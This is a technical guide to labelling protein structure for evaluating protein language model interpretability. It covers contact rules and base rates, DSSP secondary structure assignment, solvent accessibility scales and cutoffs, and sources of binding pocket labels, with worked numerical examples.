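Hockenberry and Wilke's example protein, PDB entry 1AOE, has 192 residues and 295 contacts with Cα atoms within 8 Å and a separation of at least 12. There are 16,290 pairs that far apart, so the base rate is 1.8%. The other rows below are estimates for the same protein:

| Rule | Contacts | Pairs | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cα within 8 Å, separation at least 12 | 295 | 16,290 | 1.8% |
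| Cβ within 8 Å, separation at least 12 | about 360 | 16,290 | 2.2% |
| Cα within 10 Å, separation at least 12 | about 580 | 16,290 | 3.5% |
| Cα within 8 Å, no minimum separation | at least 676 | 18,336 | at least 3.7% |

The 10 Å estimate assumes that the number of contacts grows with the volume of a sphere around each residue, so it multiplies the 8 Å count by (10/8)³, or about 1.95. The Cβ estimate uses the same scaling but starts from 7.5 Å, the Cβ cutoff that the study used for this protein in place of 8 Å on Cα. The last row adds the 381 pairs one or two positions apart, which are always within 8 Å. Including helix pairs three and four positions apart would raise that count further.

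The base rate also depends on protein length, because contacts increase roughly in proportion to L and pairs in proportion to L². With one long-range contact per residue, the base rate is 3.4% for a protein of 100 residues and 0.56% for one of 400. The number of contacts per residue also varies, and Graña and colleagues' figures imply a range of about 0.22 to 1.5 in their targets. At 0.22, even a perfect ranking would have a precision of only 44% among its top L/2 pairs, because the protein has fewer than L/2 contacts.

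Some studies adjust their scores for the base rate. Graña and colleagues divide precision by it, while *CovET*, a paper on a coevolution method, subtracts it from PR-AUC. Dividing and subtracting can give opposite rankings. A precision of 0.30 at a base rate of 0.02 is 15 times chance and 0.28 above it, while a precision of 0.50 at a base rate of 0.05 is 10 times chance and 0.45 above it. Neither adjustment makes scores from different contact rules equivalent, because the rules label different pairs as positive.

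### Which published scores can be compared

| Study | Contact rule | Separation | Pairs scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | 8 Å | At least 6 | Attention weight above 0.3 |
| Rao and colleagues | Cβ, 8 Å | The three CASP bands | Top L, L/2 and L/5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Cα, 10 Å | Long-range | Top L/2 |
| Thorstenson, on Zhang's proteins | Cβ, 8 Å | At least 24 | Top L/2 |
| Thorstenson, on recent PDB entries | Cα, 8 Å | At least 24 | Top L/2 |
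| Anishchenko and colleagues | Any heavy atom, 5 Å | More than 6 | Top L/2 |

*Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Categorical Jacobian, a contact readout that mutates each residue in turn and measures how the model's predictions at other positions change. The published paper reports a precision of 0.80 for the top L/2 long-range pairs with the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, though Thorstenson cites this figure as the precision for the top L pairs with the 650-million-parameter model. Rao and colleagues report 0.53 for the top L/2 long-range pairs with ESM-1b. The difference does not show which readout is better, because the studies used different models and proteins, and Zhang and colleagues used a more lenient contact cutoff of 10 Å.

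Contact rules can also differ within a single paper. Thorstenson reports that precision is 30 to 36 percentage points lower on recent PDB entries, chosen to avoid overlap with the model's training data, than on Zhang's proteins. He treats this drop as an upper limit on how much the overlap had inflated earlier scores, and adds that the newer proteins may be harder. But the contact rule also changes from Cβ to Cα. Hockenberry and Wilke's ratios imply that precision is roughly 27% higher with Cβ than with Cα. If that held here, a precision of 0.73 with Cβ would be about 0.58 with Cα, so the change of atom alone could explain around 15 points of the drop.

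Comparisons between methods are sound when they use the same proteins, contact rule and number of scored pairs, as Thorstenson's comparisons within each test set do. Otherwise, the evaluator should recompute the scores from the coordinates under one rule. It helps if papers state the atom used to measure distance, the rule for glycine, the distance cutoff, the minimum sequence separation, the treatment of pairs below that minimum and the resulting base rate of contacts.

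### Contacts between copies of a chain

Many proteins work as *homo-oligomers*, complexes of two or more identical chains. They include about two-thirds of human enzymes, according to *DNCON2_Inter*, a paper on predicting contacts between such chains. An attention matrix does not separate contacts between copies from contacts within a chain, and single-chain labels count the ones between copies as errors. To find contacts between copies, the evaluator takes the smallest distance between residue i in one copy and residue j in any other:

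d_inter(i, j) = min over copies a ≠ b of d(i in a, j in b).

Anishchenko and colleagues estimated how common contacts across homo-oligomer interfaces are among the L/2 most strongly coevolving residue pairs in each of 3,883 proteins. About 3% of those pairs were more than 15 Å apart within the chain, and 35% of these distant pairs touched across a homo-oligomer interface. These interface contacts therefore made up only about 1% of the top pairs, so ignoring them should have little effect on an average over many proteins. Ignoring them can have a much larger effect on the results for a single protein or a specialised head. In one enzyme (PDB entry 1YQG), a cluster of coevolving pairs was missing from the single chain's contact map, but most of those pairs were close in the homodimer.

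Another 27% of the distant pairs were in repeat proteins, which contain many similar segments. The researchers attribute these pairs mostly to misaligned sequences. An attention head that links matching positions in two repeats may likewise be responding to the repeats' similarity, so such pairs should still count as errors unless the residues are in contact.

Suppose a head's top 100 pairs include 70 contacts within the chain, 15 across an interface and 15 that are neither. Its precision is 0.70 with single-chain labels, 0.85 if interface contacts count as positive, and 70/85, or 0.82, if they are excluded. Reporting interface contacts as a separate class is most informative because it shows whether the head finds both kinds. The minimum separation should still apply, since two residues three positions apart are close within each chain anyway.

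The evaluator should choose the biological assembly before looking at the scores. When an entry had several assemblies, Anishchenko and colleagues used the one in which the most coevolving pairs were in contact. That suits a search for explanations of coevolution, but in an evaluation it would favour the predictions being tested.

Some structures contain only one chain of a protein that normally forms a complex. *Applications of contact predictions to structural biology* suggests that, in these cases, a predicted pair is more likely to be an interface contact if both residues are on the surface. This can help explain a head's errors, but it does not justify relabelling them, because changing labels only where the head was wrong can only raise its score.

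### Contacts in only one conformation

Proteins move, and a PDB entry usually records one state. An enzyme, for example, may close around the molecule it acts on, bringing together residues that are far apart in its open form. Related proteins also differ in structure, which may explain many apparent errors at moderate distances. Anishchenko and colleagues found that more than 80% of coevolving pairs 5 to 15 Å apart were within 5 Å in the structure of at least one related protein. Random pairs came into contact this way much less often, so checking more structures doesn't fully explain the result. But the result doesn't separate differences between related proteins from the movement of a single protein.

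Where the PDB has several structures of the same protein, an evaluator can compute how often each pair is in contact:

f(i, j) = structures in which i and j are in contact / structures in which both have coordinates.

If an enzyme has seven open structures and three closed ones, a pair of residues that touches only in the closed form is in contact in a fraction f = 0.3 of the structures. An evaluation based on one structure would label the pair 0 or 1, depending on which structure passed the filters. With f, the evaluator can label pairs that always touch as positive and pairs that never touch as negative, and score the rest separately.

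Counting a pair of residues as positive if they touch in any structure is simpler, but it gives heavily studied proteins more positives, because a protein with 200 structures has many more chances to show a rare contact than a protein with one. Using the same number of structures for every protein reduces this bias but limits the analysis to proteins that have enough of them.

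## Labelling secondary structure and solvent exposure

The most common structural labels for single residues are secondary structure and solvent exposure, and the program DSSP computes both. Kabsch and Sander published it in 1983 along with labels for 62 proteins, and it is still the standard. DSSP calculates its labels from atomic coordinates rather than predicting them. For secondary structure, it finds the hydrogen bonds between backbone atoms and applies fixed rules to them, so errors in these labels come from the coordinates or the rules' cutoffs.

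### Finding the hydrogen bonds

The hydrogen bonds that hold helices and sheets together run from the N–H group of one residue to the C=O group of another. Most crystal structures lack hydrogens, so DSSP has to place them. According to CMBI's *DSSP 3*, the manual for an earlier version, the program discards any hydrogens in the file and puts a new one 1.0 Å from each backbone nitrogen, with the N–H bond pointing the opposite way from the neighbouring C=O bond. Proline gets none because its side chain is bonded to the nitrogen where the hydrogen would be.

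DSSP then treats the four atoms as small electric charges. Oxygen and nitrogen are negative, carbon and hydrogen positive. The energy of the bond is

E = 27.9 × (1/r_ON + 1/r_CH − 1/r_OH − 1/r_CN) kcal/mol,

where r_ON is the distance in ångströms between O and N, and so on. The two positive terms come from like charges, which repel, and the two negative terms from opposite charges, which attract. DSSP counts a hydrogen bond if E is below −0.5.

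In a perfectly straight bond, the C, O, H and N atoms lie on one line. With N and O 2.9 Å apart and a C=O bond length of 1.23 Å, the energy is about −2.9 kcal/mol:

| Pair | Distance (Å) | Energy (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| O and N | 2.90 | +9.62 |
| C and H | 3.13 | +8.91 |
| O and H | 1.90 | −14.68 |
| C and N | 4.13 | −6.76 |
| Total | | −2.91 |

The cutoff is generous enough to accept a straight bond with N and O about 5.1 Å apart, far beyond the length of a normal hydrogen bond.

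### From bonds to states

A hydrogen bond from the C=O of residue i to the N–H of residue i + 4 makes a *turn*, and two turns in a row make an alpha helix. If residue 10 bonds to 14 and residue 11 to 15, DSSP labels residues 11 to 14 as helix (H), but not residues 10 and 15. The same rule defines the tighter 3₁₀ helix (G) using bonds from i to i + 3, and the wider π helix (I) using bonds from i to i + 5.

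Strands depend on *bridges* between distant parts of the chain. In the DSSP output for PDB entry 3KEW, given in the documentation from PDB-REDO, which now maintains DSSP, the N–H of threonine 2 bonds to the oxygen of residue 33 with an energy of −2.0, and its own oxygen bonds to the N–H of residue 35 with −2.1. DSSP therefore bridges threonine 2 to residue 34, between residues 33 and 35, which is the pattern for parallel strands. In antiparallel strands, either two facing residues bond to each other in both directions, or the residues on either side of them bond across the strands. A run of consecutive bridges forms a *ladder*, and connected ladders form a sheet.

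| Code | State | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| H | Alpha helix | Consecutive bonds from i to i + 4 |
| G | 3₁₀ helix | Consecutive bonds from i to i + 3 |
| I | π helix | Consecutive bonds from i to i + 5 |
| E | Extended strand | Bridges that form a ladder |
| B | Isolated bridge | A single bridge |
| P | Polyproline II helix | Backbone angles |
| T | Turn | Inside a turn that doesn't repeat |
| S | Bend | The chain changes direction by more than 70° over five residues |
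| blank | Loop | None of the above |

*DSSP 4* describes version 4 of the program, which added the polyproline II helix. This helix has no hydrogen bonds of its own, so the program has to recognise it from φ and ψ, the rotations about the two backbone bonds on either side of Cα. pdbrust, an independent reimplementation, looks for at least two consecutive loop residues with φ within 29° of −75° and ψ within 29° of 145°. The helix is stretched. Narwani (2017) gives its length as 9.3 Å per turn, which at three residues per turn is 3.1 Å per residue, about twice the rise of an alpha helix.

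DSSP versions also differ in which state they assign when a residue qualifies for two. Since 2012, DSSP has given the π helix priority over the alpha helix, so older label files contain fewer π helices. An evaluation should therefore state which DSSP version it used.

Several features of DSSP's output can cause errors. Its residue count treats every chain break as an extra residue, so labels indexed by that column shift after each break. In the older text format, cysteines joined by a disulfide bond appear as lower-case letters. Both cysteines in the first pair are written as "a", so a script that converts everything to capitals will read them as alanine. Loop residues have a blank as their label, which a parser that strips spaces will delete. The newer mmCIF output omits solvent accessibility unless the user adds `--calculate-accessibility`.

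### Reducing the states to three classes

Some of the nine states are rare, so most evaluations merge all nine into helix, strand and coil, where coil means everything else. The rules for merging them vary. The table includes rules from pdbrust; from *SOMSpec as a General Purpose Validated Self-Organising Map Tool*, a paper on estimating secondary structure from infrared spectra; and from *SSDraw*, which describes a program for drawing structure diagrams.

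| Rule | Helix | Strand |
|---|---|---|
| Most common | H, G, I | E, B |
| Strict | H | E |
| SOMSpec | H, G | E |
| pdbrust | H, G, I, P | E, B |
| SSDraw | Runs of at least 4 H | Runs of at least 3 E or B |

Vig and colleagues used yet another scheme when they scored attention heads, with turns and bends as the third class in place of coil.

The first eight residues of 3KEW get the states blank, E, E, G, G, G, T and blank. Three of the eight are helix under the common rule and none are under the strict rule. A latent that is active on 100 residues, of which 80 are H, 12 are G and 8 are T, has a precision of 0.92 for helices under the common rule and 0.80 under the strict one. Both figures are valid, but they aren't comparable. The pdbrust rule is harder to defend for this purpose, because it would count a helix latent's activations on extended polyproline segments as correct.

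It is best to store all nine states and merge them only when scoring. A latent that responds to alpha helices but not to other kinds of helix can then also be scored against H alone. Base rates are much higher for secondary structure than for contacts or binding sites. In the benchmark used in *Prediction of structural features and application to outer membrane protein identification*, DSSP assigned 37.9% of residues to helix, 20.4% to strand and 41.5% to coil. A PR-AUC of 0.40 for helices would therefore be close to chance on those proteins.

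### How far assignment programs agree

STRIDE, the best-known alternative to DSSP, uses hydrogen bonds as well as backbone angles. *Protein secondary structure assignment revisited* (Martin, Letellier and colleagues, 2005) found that the two programs agreed on 95.4% of residues in high-resolution crystal structures when using three classes. Programs built on other criteria can differ more. KAKSI, which Martin and colleagues designed around Cα distances and backbone angles, agreed with STRIDE on 83.5% of residues. XTLSSTR, designed to imitate how a person assigns structure by eye, agreed with DSSP on less than 81%. Martin and colleagues point out that there is no standard of truth for choosing between the programs.

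Assignment programs differ mostly in where they start and end a segment. In *A New Secondary Structure Assignment Algorithm Using Cα Backbone Fragments*, 8,352 of STRIDE's strands matched DSSP's exactly, but only 1,473 of KAKSI's did, and 4,138 of KAKSI's began one or two residues earlier. The programs also differ on very short helices. According to *An Algorithm for Protein Helix Assignment Using Helix Geometry*, the most common helix length is four residues in DSSP and ten in STRIDE. DSSP can label four residues a helix based on only two hydrogen bonds, even if the chain there doesn't follow a regular spiral.

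The differences between DSSP and STRIDE help explain a latent's apparent mistakes. If most of its false positives fall on residues where the two programs disagree, the latent probably tracks the labelled structure with a slightly different boundary. That explanation doesn't hold if they fall in the middle of loops.

The helix and sheet records already in PDB files are a poor source of labels. Martin and colleagues found such records in about 90% of files, but some come from DSSP and others from the depositors, who may have listed only the segments that interested them.

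### When a small shift changes the state

Because DSSP has a fixed energy cutoff, a tiny movement can create or remove a bond. In the straight bond above, moving the nitrogen 0.3 Å further from the oxygen weakens the energy from −2.9 to −2.1, and DSSP still counts the bond. A smaller shift can remove a weak bond. For example, if a nitrogen is in line with the C=O bond and 3.5 Å from the oxygen, and its N–H points 55° away from the oxygen, the energy is −0.52 and DSSP counts the bond. At 3.6 Å the energy is −0.49, and DSSP doesn't count it. An error of 0.1 Å is well within the uncertainty of most structures. If the lost bond was one of only two defining a four-residue helix, all four residues lose their helix label.

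Rademaker, van Dijk and colleagues (2020), in *The Future of Protein Secondary Structure Prediction Was Invented by Oleg Ptitsyn*, measured how often DSSP gives different states to the same residue in two copies of a chain. They used about 7,000 PDB files in which a crystal's asymmetric unit contained two identical chains, and left out pairs that superposed exactly, since crystallographers often force the copies to match. The states differed for 3% of residues on average, and for more than 10% in many files. The differences were most common near the ends of helices. They were about half as large after refinement with newer software, so part of the 3% comes from how researchers built the models rather than from real differences between the chains.

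Losing the last residue of a helix, like an off-by-one error, barely affects the score of a latent for whole helices but can ruin the score of a latent for helix ends. For broad latents, it makes sense to report a second score that excludes the first and last residue of every segment. For latents that seem to mark the ends, counting a hit within one residue of the boundary is fairer than requiring an exact match, as long as the random baseline is scored the same way.

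All the programs that Martin and colleagues tested assigned less helix and strand in low-resolution structures and in NMR structures. Whether a structure came from crystallography or NMR had a larger effect than its resolution. Mixing the two methods in one test set can therefore make helix and strand latents look less precise on some proteins for reasons unrelated to the language model.

### Measuring exposed surface

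Residues range from buried in the protein's interior to exposed to the surrounding water, and many are partly exposed. *Solvent-accessible surface area* measures how exposed a residue is. Lee and Richards defined it using an imaginary ball of radius 1.4 Å, about the size of a water molecule, that rolls over the protein's atoms. The ball's centre traces the accessible surface. *Exploring the Composition of Protein-Ligand Binding Sites on a Large Scale* warns against confusing this with the *molecular surface*, which follows the points where the ball touches the atoms and has a different area.

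The Shrake–Rupley method computes the area without simulating any rolling:

1. Draw a sphere around each atom, with a radius equal to the atom's own radius plus 1.4 Å.
2. Spread a fixed number of points evenly over the sphere.
3. Discard every point that lies inside the sphere of another atom, because the ball's centre cannot go there.
4. Multiply the sphere's area by the fraction of points left.

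For a carbon atom with a radius of 1.7 Å, the sphere has a radius of 3.1 Å and an area of 4π × 3.1², or about 121 Å². With 100 points on the sphere, each point represents about 1.2 Å², so the atom contributes 24 Å² if 20 points remain. Using more points gives a finer estimate. A residue's area is the sum over its atoms.

### Relative accessibility

Large residues have more surface to expose, so evaluators usually divide the exposed area by the maximum for that amino acid to get the *relative solvent accessibility*. The usual maxima come from *Maximum Allowed Solvent Accessibilites of Residues in Proteins* by Tien, Meyer and colleagues (2013). They modelled each amino acid between two glycines, rotated the backbone through the angles that real proteins adopt, and recorded the largest area. No residue in the 3,197 crystal structures they checked exceeded its theoretical maximum.

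Earlier scales were up to 20% too low, because their developers had not found the most exposed conformations. With those scales, some residues had a relative accessibility above 1. The choice of scale can also change a label. The last column uses the 1987 scale of Miller and colleagues:

| Amino acid with 45 Å² exposed | Maximum, Tien (Å²) | Relative accessibility, Tien | Relative accessibility, Miller |
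|---|---|---|---|
| Glycine | 104 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Aspartate | 193 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Tryptophan | 285 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

An exposed area of 45 Å² is a large part of a glycine's surface but a small part of a tryptophan's. With a 25% cutoff, an aspartate with that area counts as buried or exposed depending on which scale is used.

It isn't always obvious which scale a program uses. According to *Prediction of catalytic residues using Support Vector Machine*, NACCESS defines a residue's maximum area by placing it between two alanines in an extended chain. In Benkert and Biasini's *dssp.py*, part of the OpenStructure library, one maximum is 317 Å², well above the largest in Tien's scale, and is marked with the comment "TODO: source?". The safest choice is to divide DSSP's areas by Tien's maxima, since Tien and colleagues derived them with DSSP. They recommend leaving out residues at the ends of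 chains, whose relative accessibility can still exceed 1 because they lack a neighbour on one side. Residues on either side of a missing loop have the same problem.

### Where to put the cutoff

Many studies use relative accessibility to label residues as buried or exposed, but their cutoffs differ. *BLAST-based structural annotation of protein residues using Protein Data Bank* uses 20%, and 25% is also common. *SEPIa, a knowledge-driven algorithm for predicting conformational B-cell epitopes* uses 5%, so that every residue an antibody might bind counts as exposed. *Structural characterization of PPTI, a kunitz-type protein*, a study of a venom protein, classifies residues below 20% as buried and those above 50% as exposed, and leaves the rest unclassified.

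The start of 3KEW shows how much this matters. The areas come from the DSSP output, divided by Tien's maxima:

| Residue | DSSP state | Exposed area (Å²) | Relative accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leucine 1 | blank | 119 | 0.59 |
| Threonine 2 | E | 66 | 0.38 |
| Lysine 3 | E | 66 | 0.28 |
| Leucine 4 | G | 23 | 0.11 |
| Tyrosine 5 | G | 2 | 0.01 |
| Tyrosine 6 | G | 39 | 0.15 |
| Glutamate 7 | T | 138 | 0.62 |
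| Aspartate 8 | blank | 57 | 0.30 |

Seven of the eight residues are exposed with a 5% cutoff, five with 20% or 25%, and two with 50%. (Leucine 1 begins the chain, so a real evaluation would leave it out.)

A 25% cutoff on relative accessibility gives residues at 0.24 and 0.26 opposite labels, but gives residues at 0.26 and 0.95 the same one. The evaluator can avoid this problem by keeping the continuous values and comparing their distribution on residues where a latent is active with their distribution elsewhere. This shows, for instance, whether the latent is active more often on half-exposed residues, which no single cutoff can reveal.

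Binary labels are still convenient for calculating precision and AUROC, and for comparison with published work. *Structure, Not Sequence* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.827 for burial and 0.961 for strands from simple classifiers trained on ESM-2's vectors. Residues close to the burial cutoff may account for some of that gap. The evaluator should fix the cutoff before seeing the scores. *Identification of metal ion binding sites based on amino acid sequences* uses the accessibility bins that gave the best results in its tests. Choosing bins this way is reasonable when building a predictor, but in an evaluation it would inflate the latent's score.

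### Missing neighbours make residues look exposed

An area calculation includes only the atoms in its input. A leucine at the interface of a dimer might have 5 Å² exposed in the complex and 70 Å² exposed when the partner chain is absent. Removing the partner would then raise its relative accessibility from 0.02 to 0.35 and change its label from buried to exposed at any of the usual single cutoffs. If a latent for buried residues fires there, it will be scored as an error against single-chain labels. Such errors will not be random, because interfaces often contain hydrophobic residues like those in a protein's core.

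*Designer Amyloid Cell-Penetrating Peptides for Potential Use as Gene Transfer Vehicles* avoids this problem in a modelled sheet of four strands by measuring only the inner two, because the outer two looked too exposed with nothing beside them. Strand labels can fail in the same way, since a strand that pairs only with another chain has no bridges once that chain is removed.

Computing areas on the whole biological assembly accounts for burial by partner chains. Repeating the calculation on the single chain and subtracting the assembly area from the result also gives a label for interface residues. DSSP ignores non-protein atoms, as a user notes in a bug report on Bitbucket, so a residue packed against a haem group can look exposed even when the haem is in the file. The same report describes the opposite error, where DSSP seems to have counted a ligand resembling an amino acid as an extra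 residue. To include ligands, the evaluator needs a program that accepts them.

It is sometimes right to leave the ligand out. *Exploring the Composition of Protein-Ligand Binding Sites on a Large Scale* removes known ligands first to find out which residues a ligand could reach. If a label means "in the protein's interior", the calculation should arguably include a permanently bound haem but not a drug added for the experiment.

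Missing loops can cause labelling errors that are easy to overlook. If a flexible loop covers part of the protein but has no coordinates, the residues beneath it look exposed. Those residues have coordinates, so a mask for missing residues doesn't exclude them. The simplest precaution is to check whether the result changes when the test set contains only chains without internal gaps.

### Errors in the exposed area

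A small coordinate error usually changes the exposed area by a few square ångströms, and it changes a binary label only if the residue was already near the cutoff. But exposure depends on side chains, which are harder to place than the backbone. When crystallographers can't see the end of a side chain, they sometimes leave it out. A lysine modelled only as far as Cβ has the same atoms as alanine, so its area can't exceed alanine's maximum of about 129 Å². Since lysine's maximum is 236 Å², its relative exposure can't exceed 0.55, even if the real side chain is fully exposed to water. Any atoms that the missing ones would have covered also appear more exposed. Tien and colleagues removed residues with missing or ambiguous atoms from their own data, along with their immediate neighbours in the chain. An evaluator can use the mask to exclude the same kinds of residues.

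Even perfect coordinates show only one arrangement of a protein. Tien and colleagues note that a residue in a surface loop moves in and out of contact with its neighbours, while one in the core stays covered. They suggest averaging the exposure of surface residues over many conformations. NMR entries allow a rough version of this, and the venom protein study averaged each residue's area over 20 NMR models. Exposure labels from a single crystal structure are more reliable for the core than for the surface.

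## Labelling binding pockets

A *binding pocket* is a hollow or groove in a protein where a ligand binds. The ligand may be the compound that an enzyme acts on, a helper molecule such as haem, a metal ion or a drug. Secondary structure and exposure can be computed from the protein's coordinates, but a pocket label also depends on what the protein binds, which many structures don't show. Evaluators take pocket labels from ligands in PDB entries, from UniProt's curated annotations, or from the shape of the protein's surface.

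### Distance from a bound ligand

The simplest rule labels a residue positive if any of its heavy atoms lies within 4 to 5 Å of any heavy atom of the ligand. BioLiP, a database of protein–ligand interactions in the PDB, adapts the cutoff to the two atoms involved. It counts a residue as binding if at least one pair of atoms satisfies

d ≤ r₁ + r₂ + 0.5 Å,

where r₁ and r₂ are the atoms' van der Waals radii, which measure how closely unbonded atoms can pack. Two carbons, at 1.7 Å each, can be up to 3.9 Å apart. For a nitrogen and an oxygen the limit is about 3.6 Å. A fixed cutoff of 4.5 Å therefore includes residues that BioLiP leaves out. If a latent is active on 20 residues, of which 12 meet BioLiP's rule and another 5 lie within 4.5 Å, its precision is 0.60 under the first rule and 0.85 under the second.

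The program described in *PLIP 2021* identifies the type of interaction each residue makes in the pocket, such as a hydrogen bond, a salt bridge or a metal complex, which distance alone doesn't show. Interaction type is a better label for a latent that is active only on the residues that bind a metal ion, because that latent would have low recall against the whole pocket.

As with exposure labels, the ligand search should cover the whole assembly, because a ligand can touch several chains. *Q-BioLiP* reports that BioLiP misses some of these interactions because it stores proteins as single chains. HIV-1 protease, for example, is a homodimer that binds its inhibitors between its two chains. A PDB file usually lists a small-molecule ligand under one chain's identifier, so a script that loads only the other chain finds no ligand and labels the entire pocket negative.

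### Which ligands count

Many molecules in a crystal structure are unrelated to the protein's function. Crystallographers add glycerol to prevent ice, and sulfate or polyethylene glycol to make the protein crystallise. Sodium ions come from the buffer. *Databases of ligand-binding pockets and protein-ligand interactions* points out that the PDB's biological assemblies still include these additives. A script that accepts every non-protein molecule as a ligand will label a pocket wherever glycerol stuck to the protein.

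BioLiP is a database meant to include only biologically relevant ligands. *I-TASSER server* describes its four steps of automatic filtering, which are followed by a manual check against the literature. By September 2021 the database had 529,047 entries, according to *Artificial intelligence in the prediction of protein–ligand interactions*. The same review describes LigASite, a smaller dataset whose fully automatic filter uses the number of heavy atoms in the ligand and the number of contacts the ligand makes with the protein.

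Simple ligand filters can remove real ligands along with additives. A minimum size that removes single-atom buffer ions also removes the zinc in an enzyme's active site. A list of banned molecules removes glycerol even from glycerol kinase, the enzyme that acts on it. Sulfate is ambiguous because it often binds where the protein normally binds a phosphate group. One reasonable compromise is to exclude common additives unless UniProt lists the molecule as a ligand of that protein, and to mask the residues around ambiguous molecules.

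### Merging several entries

Each entry shows only the ligands present in one experiment. Suppose an enzyme has three entries. In the first, its natural substrate touches residues 40, 43, 88 and 120. In the second, an inhibitor touches 43, 88, 120 and 155. The third has no ligand. The enzyme has four positives or none, depending on which entry passes the quality filters. Merging all three gives five. The evaluator has to convert residue numbers to UniProt positions before merging. BioLiP helps by listing binding residues in both the depositors' numbering and a corrected one.

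As with contacts, merging labels across structures gives heavily studied proteins more positives. The effect can be very large for drug targets, because some laboratories soak crystals in hundreds of small compounds to see where any of them bind. Two ways to reduce this bias are to keep a separate label for each type of ligand and to record the fraction of ligand-bound structures in which each residue touches the ligand.

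Evaluators can also pool binding-site labels across related proteins. *Systematic domain-based aggregation of protein structures* searched the sequences of 91,063 BioLiP structures for 16,712 types of domain, to pool ligands from many proteins by their position in a shared domain. Pooling can supply labels for a protein that nobody has solved with its ligand. But a related protein may bind something else or may have lost the site. Pooled labels also favour latents that only recognise the domain family, because every member is labelled at the same positions.

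### Curated annotations

UniProt's curators record binding residues from published experiments, structures and comparisons with related proteins. An evidence code shows which kind of support each annotation has. The annotations include proteins without an experimental structure, and their residue positions need no mapping if the model reads the UniProt sequence. Simon and Zou used annotations from Swiss-Prot, the manually reviewed part of UniProt, and matched up to 2,548 latents per layer of ESM-2 to concepts that included binding sites.

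Curated sites are usually smaller than distance-based ones. For a typical protein kinase, UniProt lists a loop of nine residues and one lysine as binding ATP, while a 4.5 Å rule might mark about 20 residues. A latent active on exactly those 20 would have a precision of 0.50 against the curated label and 1.00 against the distance label. UniProt's evidence codes record whether a site was observed experimentally or inferred from a related sequence. A match to an inferred site shows that the latent follows sequence similarity, which is weaker evidence than a match to an observed site, so an evaluation can report the annotations with experimental evidence separately.

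### Pockets from shape

Pocket finders detect suitable cavities without needing a ligand. The widely used program fpocket fits spheres that each touch four atoms and contain none. Very small spheres fit between tightly packed atoms in the core, and very large ones rest on the open surface, so fpocket keeps those with radii of roughly 3 to 6 Å. It then groups neighbouring spheres into pockets, which it ranks.

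P2Rank, another popular tool, finds pockets with machine learning. It spreads points over the protein's surface and describes each one by the shape and chemistry of its surroundings. A classifier trained on known protein–ligand complexes scores how likely a ligand is to bind at each point, and P2Rank clusters the high-scoring points into pockets. Its labels therefore depend on the training complexes as well as on shape.

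Most proteins have several cavities, and many of them bind nothing. Counting every cavity as positive raises the base rate and rewards a latent for detecting concavity in general. Keeping only the top-ranked cavity misses at least one site in proteins with two real sites. Some pockets also close when empty. According to *Learnt representations of proteins can be used for accurate prediction*, most binding-site predictors were designed for structures that already contain a ligand, so they may do worse on empty ones. That study builds its own predictor from learnt protein representations. Labels from such a predictor are a poor test of a language model, since both may have learned the same patterns from sequences.

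### Why an unlabelled residue may still be in a pocket

A residue near a ligand is probably in a pocket, but a residue with no ligand nearby may be in one too. Experimenters may have solved the structure without the ligand, or the site may be undiscovered. The mask for missing coordinates doesn't exclude these residues, because they have coordinates.

Take 1,000 proteins of 300 residues, each with a pocket of 15 residues. A latent is active on 12 of the 15 in every protein, and on 3 residues elsewhere. Now suppose that only 600 of the proteins have an entry with the ligand, and that the script labels every residue in the other 400 as negative:

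| | Complete labels | Labels for 600 proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| PR-AUC | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Base rate | 5% | 3% |
| Precision / base rate | 16 | 16 |

The latent behaves the same way in both columns, but in the second, 4,800 correct activations count as false positives. If labels are missing at random, the measured precision is the true precision multiplied by the share of pocket residues that have a label. Recall doesn't change, because it is calculated only over labelled positives. The base rate falls by the same factor as precision, so the ratio of precision to base rate also stays the same, which is a good reason to report it. The share of attention that Vig and colleagues found going to binding sites may be an underestimate for the same reason.

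Labels are not missing at random. Suppose a latent for a neglected enzyme family has a true precision of 0.80, but only 20% of the family's pocket residues have labels. Its measured precision is 0.16. A latent for a popular drug target has a true precision of only 0.50, but 95% of the target's pocket residues have labels, so its measured precision is 0.48. The missing labels reverse the ranking, and dividing both measured precisions by one base rate for the whole test set doesn't correct it.

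The most effective remedy is to score only proteins that have at least one relevant ligand. In the example, this brings precision back to 0.80. It can't account for undiscovered second sites in the remaining proteins, so a stricter scheme combines the sources. It labels residues near a relevant ligand as positive, and those with no ligand nearby in any entry, no annotation and no predicted cavity as negative. The evaluator masks all other residues.

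Some apparent false positives will be real binding sites that the database does not label. Simon and Zou used latents to suggest annotations missing from databases. An evaluator can estimate how common unlabelled sites are by checking a sample of unlabelled residues against the literature, including some where the latent does not activate.

### Ligands in predicted structures

Distance rules can't find pockets in AlphaFold DB's standard models because they contain no ligands. The models often still have the cavity, however. The model of human myoglobin, for example, has an empty haem-shaped space that a pocket finder could detect.

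Hekkelman, de Vries and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaFill*, describe a program that copies ligands into AlphaFold models from experimental structures of related proteins. It works in four steps:

1. Search PDB-REDO, a collection of re-refined PDB structures, for relatives with more than 25% sequence identity over at least 85 residues.
2. Superpose each relative on the AlphaFold model.
3. For each ligand in the relative, superpose again using only the backbone atoms within 6 Å of the ligand.
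4. Copy the ligand across, unless a closer relative has already supplied the same compound within 3.5 Å of that position.

AlphaFill considers 2,694 compounds, which cover over 95% of ligand occurrences in the PDB. It excludes crystallisation agents and the heavy metals that crystallographers add to help solve a structure, according to *Structural Bioinformatics and Deep Learning of Metalloproteins*. Of the 995,411 models available in February 2022, 586,137 received at least one ligand. The remaining 41% include proteins that bind ligands but have no suitable relative, so residues in that 41% should count as unknown.

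Most of the 12 million transplants come from distant relatives:

| Ligand | Transplants at 25% identity or more | At 70% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Haem | 45,968 | 7,850 |
| ATP | 119,001 | 7,223 |
| Zinc | 639,282 | 36,315 |
| Sodium | 1,067,005 | 53,329 |

The large number of sodium ions suggests that AlphaFill's own exclusions are not strict enough for pocket labels, and an evaluator would need to filter the results again.

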